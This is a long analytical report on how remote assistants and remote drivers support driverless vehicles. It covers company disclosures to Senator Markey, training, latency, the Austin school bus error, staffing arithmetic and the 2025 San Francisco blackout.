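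Waymo's tool is harder to classify. It is for a car stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee could prompt the car to creep forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Whether this tool would count as remote driving depends on whether the command goes to the planning software or straight to the controls, which Waymo did not explain to Markey. In 2025, Waymo had the certification firm TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance, partly to check that the work was assistance and not driving. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its practice follows the industry's guidance.

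Aurora and May Mobility have ruled out remote driving. Aurora points out that if its own staff cannot steer a truck from a distance, an intruder in the network cannot either. However, a truck that remains stuck even with remote advice has to wait for somebody to come and move it. Tesla allows remote driving, which makes rescues quicker but requires it to protect the connection used to move the car. Its safeguards include hardware-based login checks, a speed limit and a test of the connection before the vehicle accepts any command.

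Companies also differ in what their remote staff can see and hear. Motional's remote assistants can use the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin. Tesla's assistants can talk with a rider who asks for help. Zoox's can see and hear what the ADS detects, and they can also see its planned next move. Zoox's staff also monitor the fleet, but the company describes them as outside the loop until a vehicle sends a request. Tesla's staff answer requests from a queue and cannot connect to a car at will.

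### Training, shifts and fatigue

Most of the companies require a driving licence and a clean driving record, although few of their remote staff will ever control a vehicle. Tesla requires its remote staff to have held a US licence for at least three years and prefers people who have worked in ride-hailing. Aurora has retrained some of its vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences. Waymo also tests for colour blindness and spatial recognition. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says Motional makes an exception for a few people who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. If they do the job well, remote staff need to know the traffic rules but don't need to be able to drive.

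Training at Motional takes about 60 days and includes classroom lessons, practice on a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility's trainees start in simulations, move to live vehicles on private roads and finish on public roads. Waymo certifies workers separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. A worker who makes a mistake loses the certificate immediately and has to retrain before returning to live work.

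Waymo measures performance by correctness and handling time, and Motional by successful outcomes and the time needed to connect and resolve a request. Rewarding speed carries a risk, as it does with takeovers in level 3 cars. A remote assistant whose car has stopped safely can usually take another ten seconds, although the drivers behind may have to wait.

Remote workers at Aurora have twelve-hour shifts, a long time to stay ready for questions. The company runs trucks around the clock and lets staff leave their workstations for breaks, report fatigue without penalty and take time off for it. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Before each shift, its remote assistants answer questions about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them. Waymo's remote assistants can log out whenever they feel tired, and the software passes their tasks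 to others. The company also randomly tests 45% of them for drugs and alcohol every three months.

The right limit on shift length probably depends on how busy the workers are. Someone who answers requests all day may tire from the workload, while someone who gets two requests a night is closer to Bainbridge's operator in a quiet control room. No company gave Markey figures on how errors change over a shift, so the letters don't show whether 12 hours is too long.

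### The dispute over staff in the Philippines

Markey sent his questions on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told him that some of the company's remote assistants work overseas. About half of them turned out to be in two cities in the Philippines. NDTV reports that Markey called the practice "completely unacceptable". None of the other six companies uses remote assistants overseas.

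Senator Markey has several objections to using overseas centres. Longer connections add delay, so advice may be out of date when it arrives. The centres may fall under foreign law instead of US cybersecurity and data-protection rules. In his letter to the companies, quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), he raised the possibility that hostile actors could physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". The overseas staff hold Philippine licences and have not passed a US driving test. He also objected to moving American jobs abroad.

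Waymo's main reply, in its public statement *Advice, not control* (2026), is that its remote assistants never drive and that the ADS can reject their suggestions. The company also argues that distance matters little because delay depends more on the route through the network than on physical distance, although its own figures show a longer delay from abroad. It trains its staff in the Philippines in local US road rules and requires them to have good English. A team based entirely in the United States handles the most complex events, including crashes.

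If Waymo's description is right, the takeover argument is overstated. Intruders in a remote assistance centre, whether in Michigan or abroad, could do harm by giving wrong answers to cars that request help, but they could not pick a car and steer it. The objection about licences is stronger, because many requests depend on local rules and customs. But a US licence is only a rough test of that knowledge, since traffic law varies by state and somebody who passed a test in Michigan may be advising a car in Texas. Each centre's error rate would be a better test, but Waymo gave Markey no such figures.

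California has since passed a law on remote drivers. From July 2028, they must be in the United States and hold US licences, according to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA). An earlier version of the bill applied the same rules to remote assistants and required a California licence. The Reason Foundation, in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, objected that the two jobs are vastly different and that the licence rule was arbitrary. If the final rule covers only remote drivers, as the summary indicates, it does not affect Waymo's staff in the Philippines as long as their work counts as advice. Where a company may hire would then depend on the distinction between sensing, planning and acting.

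### How often do people step in?

Markey asked seven companies how many remote sessions they have per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions change the vehicle's driving plan. All seven withheld the figures. May Mobility argued that the figures could be misleading because companies do not count sessions in a standard way. Waymo called them trade secrets and added that the raw number of requests is not material, since the automated driving system resolves the great majority before a person answers. That is a fair objection to publishing only the number of requests, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the driving plan.

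Waymo has disclosed enough to calculate a rough upper limit on the labour involved. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or 11,760 hours of work a week, and provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week. That is less than two minutes of remote assistance per trip, including time spent waiting for requests. Each trip involved about ten miles of driving, including empty miles, which might take a taxi driver half an hour in a city, so by this measure automation has removed most of the driver's labour.

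The ceiling is little guide to what people did with the time, because two minutes could cover one difficult problem or a dozen quick confirmations. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially but does not say by how much. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. The drop suggests progress on that problem, but these are shares of a total that could have risen or fallen.

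Markey's office concludes that the companies are hiding their vehicles' "true level of autonomy". That doesn't quite follow in SAE's terms, because even a level 4 vehicle can request advice frequently. But the missing figures matter for judging how far a company could expand without hiring many more people, and how often a remote worker's answer kept a car out of danger. The companies maintain that remote help only gets a safe car moving again. Tesla also hasn't disclosed how often its staff have taken direct control, so nobody outside the company knows.

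Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and announced a bill that would set standards for latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, March 2026).

### After a crash

Some remote work begins only when something has gone wrong. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, had just dropped off a passenger near an elementary school and was driving on with nobody inside. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing across the street and ran out between two vehicles. The Waymo car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked, but it hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and the car stopped in its lane almost immediately.

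After the collision, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The account does not give the time between these steps. It also does not mention any remote worker involvement before the impact, which fits Waymo's statement that remote assistance has no role in avoiding collisions as they happen.

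A driver at the scene would have had the same duties to stop, call for help and wait, but could also have got out and looked at the child, which the remote workers in Michigan could not do. The crash happened outside a school in daylight, so many adults were probably nearby. On an empty road at night, an injured person might be alone until an ambulance arrived, and the remote worker would have to judge the injuries from cameras and microphones.

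Waymo assigns such events to its US-based Event Response Team, made up of its most senior remote assistants. They talk to the police and any passenger, arrange towing, and collect the photographs, police reports and sensor logs that regulators require. Wolf and colleagues list more emergency duties, including answering calls from people inside or outside the vehicle, switching on the hazard lights, opening the doors for an evacuation and sending a replacement vehicle. Their list covers medical emergencies and vandalism on board as well as crashes.

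### Driving a car from an office

Some companies use remote driving as the service itself rather than to rescue an ADS. The Berlin company Vay began doing this commercially in Las Vegas in 2024. A remote driver brings an empty rental car to the customer, who drives it normally and leaves it at the destination. A remote driver then takes it to the next customer.

Shi and colleagues use the term "continuous remote driving" for a person driving the whole way from a distance with no ADS at work. The car looks driverless to passers-by because nobody is on board while it moves between customers, but the remote worker is fully its driver. That person must watch the road without a break and has no ADS to reject a bad decision. Connection delay therefore matters far more than it does when a remote worker only gives advice, and the vehicle needs an automatic way to stop if the connection fails. Germany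 has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, under an ordinance that runs for five years.

Vay's model needs one remote driver for each moving empty car. It saves labour because the customer does most of the driving, and because a remote driver who has delivered one car can start on another across town without travelling there.

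## How reliably can people help a vehicle from a distance?

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side, were out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, in daylight and clear weather. It stopped and sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which Texas law forbids. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account, which draws on video of the scene.

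There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the assistant in Michigan answered, so several people at the scene did no better than the assistant. Some of those drivers may have seen the signals and ignored them, though, whereas the assistant only had to say whether the signals were on. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have looked when the flashing lights were momentarily dark, or may have seen other cars passing the bus and assumed that it wasn't loading, but these are guesses.

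The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. The assistant was in the United States, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who do not need a US licence, does not explain this error. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, because the car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question and the stop arms were still out after the answer came back.

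Waymo maintains that the car's ADS can reject advice, but in Austin the ADS had asked about the fact that would have justified a refusal. Once it accepted the answer "No", it had a stationary bus and perhaps a clear lane ahead, and driving past a parked bus is normally fine. The law makes drivers wait while a bus is loading, even when the lane looks clear, because a child may run out from in front of it. Checking for obstacles therefore cannot replace knowing whether the bus is loading.

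### The recall dealt with a different fault

Waymo had filed a recall over school buses a month before the Austin error, and its explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's engineers had designed the ADS to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In September 2025, most of the fleet received a software release that changed how the ADS predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the ADS could identify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and move the car off while the red lights were still flashing. Engineers found the fault in October, and Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

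That explanation doesn't mention a remote assistant. The fault was in how the ADS weighed two duties, waiting for the bus and keeping out of its way. On 12 January, by contrast, the ADS waited until a person gave it wrong information, an error the correction was not meant to prevent. The recall report mentions other improvements around school buses but doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether sending questions to an assistant was one of them.

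Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. By early January the district had counted about two dozen in all (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The agency has not yet determined the causes, so it is unclear how many incidents came from the software and how many from a remote assistant.

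On 3 December, before the January error, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria the ADS or an assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked for video of any remote involvement in the incidents and an explanation of how Waymo changes the screens its assistants use.

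Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, has said that the company's cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. But Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimates that they break school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. Neither claim is easy to check. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman calls his estimate back-of-the-envelope and explains that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, someone has to witness a violation for it to be reported.

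The NTSB's inquiry began in January 2026 and is still open. The board published its preliminary account in March and later added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry began.

### What the cameras leave out

A driver in the car can feel it slow down, hear a siren before the ambulance comes into view and notice movement at the edge of their vision. A remote worker relies on video shown on flat screens, and the picture quality depends on the mobile network. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, summarise earlier research on remote driving. Unnatural camera positions and uncertain scale make it harder to judge where things are. Without the feel of the car, people know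 less about what it is doing, and delay and poor video slow their responses.

Engineers can restore some of the sensory cues that remote drivers lose. Vay, which delivers rental cars by remote driving, sends street noise from microphones on the car to the driver's headphones and displays braking and acceleration forces on the screen.

It is harder to give a remote assistant what a driver would have seen in the minutes before the request. Somebody driving towards the bus in Austin might have seen it pull up and the stop arms swing out. The assistant received a question about a scene already under way, perhaps just after answering one from another city. Bainbridge's process workers came in early to get a feel for the plant, but a remote assistant can't do that for a street. A replay of the last ten seconds would help, but watching it would delay the answer by ten seconds.

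How much a remote assistant misses depends on what they are asked. They need little more than clear video of a light to say whether it is flashing. Suggesting a way round a lorry that is being unloaded is harder, because the assistant has to estimate gaps and guess what the people near it will do next. The Austin question was an easy one, which makes the wrong answer more worrying.

### Learning to drive from a desk

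Remote driving depends much more on perception than answering questions does. Most studies of it took place in simulators or on closed courses, but Hans and Adamy used Vay's records from public streets in Las Vegas. Hans works in Vay's operational safety department, which supported the research. Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 trainees drove 14,292 km from a desk while a safety driver sat in the car, ready to override them. Conditions were easy, with daylight, no rain and speed limits of 35 mph or less.

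The safety drivers had to step in 183 times because of something the trainee did or failed to do, which is once every 78 km, or about once every three and a half hours of driving. Hans and Adamy excluded interventions that followed a technical failure or another road user's mistake. Most cases were fairly mild. In 104, the car forced other road users to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or committed a lesser violation such as not stopping at a stop sign, or would have done so without the intervention. Only two carried a significant chance of damage to the car. Beginners tended to brake late for signs and react late to other road users.

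The trainees improved quickly. Interventions per kilometre fell steeply over each person's first 400 km and then levelled off. People with less than 200 km of experience needed significantly more interventions than those with 200 to 500 km, but the 200 to 500 km group did not differ significantly from those with 500 to 800 km.

This curve may overstate how well the training worked. If all 25 trainees had driven from the 500 km mark to the 800 km mark, they would have covered 7,500 km in total, but the records for that stretch contain only 4,665 km, so some trainees had not got that far or had left. If the weaker trainees were missing, part of the apparent learning came from a change in who was driving.

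Braking remained the hardest part. In a separate set of records, 20 remote drivers covered 2,644 km, some of it with nobody in the car, and braked harshly 558 times, or about once every 5 km. Harsh braking here means slowing by more than 2.5 metres per second every second, which passengers would notice but is well short of an emergency stop. Of the 19 drivers who filled in a questionnaire, 11 said braking was a challenge, mainly because they could not feel the car slowing and had trouble judging speed and distance. The experienced drivers had found ways to compensate. One lifted off the accelerator a few metres before it seemed necessary, and another lined up a marker on the screen with the stop line.

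It is hard to compare these people with ordinary motorists, because nobody rides along with ordinary motorists to count their late stops. The results also apply only partly to remote assistance. An assistant who suggests a path between two parked vans has to judge the gap from a similar picture, but the ADS can measure the gap itself and doesn't need anyone to brake for it.

### What a delay costs

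Latency delays both the picture a remote driver sees and the commands the driver sends back. At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres a second. If the picture takes 200 milliseconds to arrive and the command takes another 100 to return, the car covers about 4.2 metres in that time, roughly the length of a small hatchback. The driver's reaction time adds to this distance. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car will be less than 11 metres away when the command arrives, even if the driver reacts instantly.

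The delays companies reported to Markey vary considerably. The table shows the one-way delays and how far a car would travel during each at 50 km/h. A dash marks a figure his office did not publish.

| Company and direction | Usual delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 1.4–1.9 m | 500 ms (6.9 m) |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 2.1 m | – |
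| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 3.5 m | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m | – |
| Motional, vehicle to worker | 300 ms | 4.2 m | – |
| Motional, worker to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.1 m | – |
| Zoox | – | – | 333 ms (4.6 m) |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – | – |

Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer. Tesla's lack of figures matters most, because its staff may drive a car remotely. At their 10 mph limit, though, a car travels only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

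Citing a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, Markey's office says that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A single threshold is rather crude, since the same delay is more dangerous at higher speeds. Variation in the delay also matters, because a driver can learn to allow for a steady delay, as Vay's drivers learned to brake early, but not for one that jumps from 100 to 500 milliseconds without warning.

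According to the same office, no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous. There are good reasons to expect the limit to be much higher. The ADS keeps braking and steering while it waits, and often the car is standing still. Most of the wait is also the time the assistant takes to think, so the distance to the Philippines is a minor issue for advice. If an assistant takes five seconds to read and answer a question, a pedestrian can walk seven metres in that time, and the extra 100 milliseconds on Waymo's overseas connection adds only 14 centimetres.

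Delay still matters when the right answer changes. Suppose an assistant correctly answers that a parked school bus has its signals off, and the bus driver switches them on a second later. The answer is now wrong. Zoox told Markey that its vehicles would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality. That is the right rule, but it works only if the ADS can recognise the change without help. Giving each answer an expiry time is a simpler safeguard. May Mobility's system already blocks expired commands, though the company describes this under cybersecurity.

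A car moving at 50 km/h travels 69 metres while an assistant spends five seconds on an answer, so advice about a particular gap or lane may arrive after the car has passed it. When an assistant watches a vehicle through a stretch of road outside its operational design domain, delay matters almost as much as it does in remote driving.

Markey's office objects to companies' assumption that a vehicle can find a safe place to stop without advice if it loses its connection. The objection has some merit when the vehicle has asked for help because it can't find a way through.

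### Making errors rarer and less harmful

Better screens are the obvious remedy, and probably a cheap one. Vay's drivers see the car's planned path, an extra metre of margin on each side and the current delay. An assistant judging a school bus might need something different, such as a magnified clip of the lights and stop arms that is long enough to show several flashes. Interiano describes how Aurora records every remote session and, when a worker makes an error, looks at whether its tools or procedures should change. That is sensible, because retraining one worker doesn't help the next one who sees the same unclear picture.

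The screen could also show the ADS's estimate of the situation, as Zoox's already does. This may draw an assistant's eye to a stop arm in the corner of the image, but it may also lead a busy assistant to agree with whatever the software suggests, in which case the human check adds little. Alternatively, the software could hide its estimate from the assistant and combine it with the assistant's answer afterwards.

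The arithmetic for this is simple. Let p be the ADS's estimate of the probability that the signals are on, and let e be the share of answers that assistants get wrong, whether the right answer is yes or no. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)).

Suppose assistants are wrong 2% of the time. If the ADS initially estimates a 50% probability that the signals are on, a "No" lowers it to 2%. If the initial estimate is 95%, the probability is still 28% after the "No", and the car should stay where it is. These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not published the ADS's estimate in Austin. But they show that to be able to reject advice, the ADS has to keep its own estimate and weigh the answer against it, rather than replace the estimate with the answer.

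A second opinion works on the same principle. If two assistants each make a mistake once in 50 answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 2,500. But they would be looking at the same pictures from the car's cameras. If half of all mistakes come from pictures that would mislead anybody, both will be wrong about once in 100 answers, which only halves the error rate. The formula above has the same weakness, since the ADS uses those cameras too. Companies could limit the extra work by asking for a second opinion only when the first answer would release the car, because wrongly holding it is less serious. In Austin, a wrong "Yes" would have caused only a short wait.

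Training helps remote drivers. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, found that Vay's drivers improved over their first 600 km, and that detailed preparation for the particular streets worked better than the other methods they compared. It is easy to teach drivers the streets when they all drive in one part of Las Vegas. An assistant who answers questions from a dozen cities cannot know all their streets, though a company could assign people to regions. Training would probably do little to prevent an error like the one in Austin, because American school buses look much alike and it is hard to believe that anyone doing this job didn't know what a stop arm is. Inattention or a poor picture seems a more likely cause, but only the NTSB's findings can settle that.

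Because people will sometimes be wrong, the most promising remedy is a rule that keeps the car stopped unless the assistant and the ADS both clear it to move. The car would pass a bus only if the assistant said that the signals were off and the ADS had also detected no flashing lights and no extended arm for several seconds. If the ADS could not tell, the car would wait for the bus to leave. Rewording the question wouldn't provide this protection, because an assistant who misreads the picture will wrongly confirm that the signals are off just as easily as deny that they are on.

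Waiting at a school bus stop usually causes little delay, since the bus will soon drive away. But a bus may break down with its lights on, and then a more senior employee has to be able to overrule the ADS. Waiting is less suitable elsewhere. At a railway crossing, for example, a car stopped on the tracks needs to leave at once.

Koopman says Waymo could have avoided the question by using apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them, or by putting safety drivers in the cars. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving, but Waymo refused. Pausing service for a few hours a day would have been the surest remedy while engineers looked for the cause, though it would have inconvenienced passengers who wanted rides at those times.

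Waymo told California's transport regulator, the CPUC, that a car at a dark traffic signal may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and that it waits until somebody answers. This cautious default avoids hasty decisions, but it leaves the car stationary for as long as the request goes unanswered. During a blackout in December 2025, requests began to arrive far faster than usual.

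## How many vehicles can one remote worker support?

A small team of remote assistants can serve a large fleet as long as the vehicles need help at different times. During the San Francisco blackout, too many needed it at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The 70 included the Event Response Team, which handles crashes, so fewer were free for ordinary questions. Fewer than 3,000 vehicles were also on the road at any time. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, an average of 23,800 miles every hour, day and night. If a car covers 20 miles in an hour of driving, about 1,200 cars were moving at a typical moment, or 17 for each assistant.

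Whether 70 assistants are plenty or barely enough depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each request takes to answer, which neither ratio shows.

Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that has since closed, disclosed more than Waymo has. In November 2023 it told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that the cars received help every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote that assistants were helping a car 2% to 4% of the time. These figures imply that an assistant was busy for between 30% and 80% of a shift. Pony.ai, which runs driverless taxis in China, told investors in 2025 that it aimed to have one assistant for every 30 vehicles by the end of that year. Comparisons between companies are unreliable because a company can count its whole fleet or only the cars on the road.

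### Requests multiplied by time

The average number of busy assistants equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes, in hours. Waymo doesn't publish its request rate, so the rates below are assumptions. If its cars send one request every 20 miles and an assistant spends 30 seconds on each, the 1,190 requests an hour keep about 10 people busy. If the cars send one every 5 miles and each takes 60 seconds, the 4,760 requests an hour keep 79 people busy.

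Both cases have one assistant for every 43 vehicles. In the first, about 60 of the 70 assistants have nothing to do. In the second, the 70 assistants can answer only 4,200 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by about 560 every hour. Waymo's assistants evidently keep up in an ordinary week, so their real workload must be lighter than in the second case.

Ten assistants could not comfortably handle enough requests to occupy ten people full time, because requests arrive unevenly and assistants can't use quiet periods to answer requests that haven't arrived yet. The table shows results from a standard queueing formula for the first case, assuming that requests arrive at random and that answer times vary around an average of 30 seconds.

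| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 68% | 20 seconds |
| 13 | 29% | 3 seconds |
| 15 | 10% | Less than 1 second |

With 15 assistants, each is idle a third of the time, and that idle time keeps waits short. Demand also varies over the day, and Waymo said in its letter to Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many people it needs.

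Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity, because busy moments in one place coincide with quiet ones in another. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, estimated the remote staff needed if all peak-hour traffic in large American cities were driverless. In one version of the calculation, remote workers would be busy 87% of the time in New York and 73% of the time in Phoenix, which has a third of the traffic.

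Daw and colleagues took their request rates from California's disengagement reports, in which companies listed each time a test car's automated mode ended because of a failure or a safety concern. Disengagements are a poor substitute for requests. Cruise reported one every 5,205 miles in 2018, but its cars were getting remote help every four to five miles in 2023, about a thousand times as often. Daw and colleagues partly make up for this by assuming that each disengagement creates hundreds of small tasks, with software simulating many possible next scenes and sending them to different workers.

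Remote driving needs far more people than remote advice does, because a remote driver is occupied for as long as the truck needs driving. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) includes a scenario with 125 remote drivers for 250 trucks, half as many drivers as if each truck had its own.

### Several vehicles at once

The arithmetic assumes that an assistant works equally fast whether the requests come from five cars or fifty. This is reasonable if the assistant sees one request at a time, but less so if they have to keep track of several vehicles at once. Most of the evidence on tracking several vehicles comes from research on drones.

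According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones, given moderate automation, but control the missions of no more than three. Display aids and decision tools improved performance but did little to raise that limit. In another experiment, reported in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants managed three drones fairly well but found it harder to manage more than six. The researchers attributed this to interactions between drones, which increase faster than the number of drones. Going from three drones to six, for example, raises the number of pairs from three to 15. Software that let people direct drones in teams reduced the workload.

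Waymo's cars mostly operate independently of one another, and an assistant doesn't watch them between requests, so the assistant isn't supervising 43 cars in this sense. The drone limits are a better guide for a fleet manager, or for someone trying to clear six robotaxis blocking one another at a junction.

Switching between vehicles takes time even when the requests are unrelated. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes an experiment with automated vehicles at road works in which one person received requests from several vehicles in parallel, and the researchers compared ways of controlling the vehicles. Suppose an assistant needs ten seconds to understand a new scene. If an urgent request interrupts a half-finished one, the assistant needs another ten seconds on returning to the first. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns that workload depends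 on how new requests are assigned while an operator is still handling one, and that too few requests may make people less vigilant.

### The evening of 20 December 2025

Average demand is a useful guide to staffing only when vehicles run into trouble independently. If all 3,000 Waymo cars requested help at the same moment, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per request would need about 21 minutes to answer them all. The average car would wait more than ten minutes, perhaps in a traffic lane. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that 19,072 remote workers could support automated driving across the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, but an emergency affecting 147,000 vehicles at once would leave each worker with nearly eight vehicles to help.

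San Francisco had a smaller version of this emergency when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. As a precaution in its early days, the company had also let the cars check with a remote assistant first, and this had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

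It also worked for the first few hours of this outage. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reports that its cars encountered dark signals from noon without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars were left waiting at dark junctions. Waymo had been calling cars back to the depot since about 3 p.m. because its facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

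Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals. (Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops rather than cars.) Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

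The number of cars doesn't explain the backlog. If Waymo had as many assistants in December as in February, they could have answered one 30-second question from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes. But Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and each one could produce a new request. The assistants were also serving Waymo's other cities, and a crowded junction without working signals probably takes longer to judge than an ordinary one.

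Poor systems for ranking and assigning requests are another possible cause. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that they could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car at the front is 200th in the queue for remote help, helping the car behind it first achieves nothing. Smith also says that a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

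Callers to Waymo's hotline for first responders also had to wait. City staff made 31 calls, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Meanwhile, stalled cars got in the way of emergency crews.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" more than a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports this, because nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Waymo later told city supervisors that it had delayed the suspension so that riders could finish their trips. But the cars' design also contributed, because engineers had programmed them to send a request and wait for an answer in a situation that hundreds of them would face on the same evening.

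### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they request fewer confirmations. The company told supervisors in March that it had created a system for ranking operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

Marking a region probably has the largest effect of these changes, because one decision can replace hundreds of answers. It also removes a human check at many junctions, so the cars have to judge dark signals well on their own. More than 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that they can, though Waymo hasn't disclosed how many involved an assistant.

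San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood also wanted more people, and a way to bring in many more in an emergency. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would add capacity. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had also withheld the number of stops at first. Waymo released that number three weeks later.

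Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour would be expensive. To answer 3,000 simultaneous requests within two minutes, at 30 seconds each, Waymo would need 750 assistants on duty, more than ten times as many as it had. Nearly all of them would be idle on a normal day. A reserve of trained employees who usually do other work would cost less, but they would need time to log in and regular practice.

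Extra remote staff can't help if the cars lose contact with them. The blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An earthquake could knock out networks over a larger area, and the cars would have to clear the road without remote advice. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle that case.

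### Mass stoppages in 2026

Like Waymo's cars, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu have stopped together. At least 100 cars from its Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police attributed this to a "system failure", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, writes that passengers were stuck for hours and that videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the cars. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level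 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

The early reports don't explain what failed. If all the cars relied on whatever failed, more remote assistants would have made little difference, because the cars could not have acted on their advice. Baidu would have needed people on the road to move the cars.

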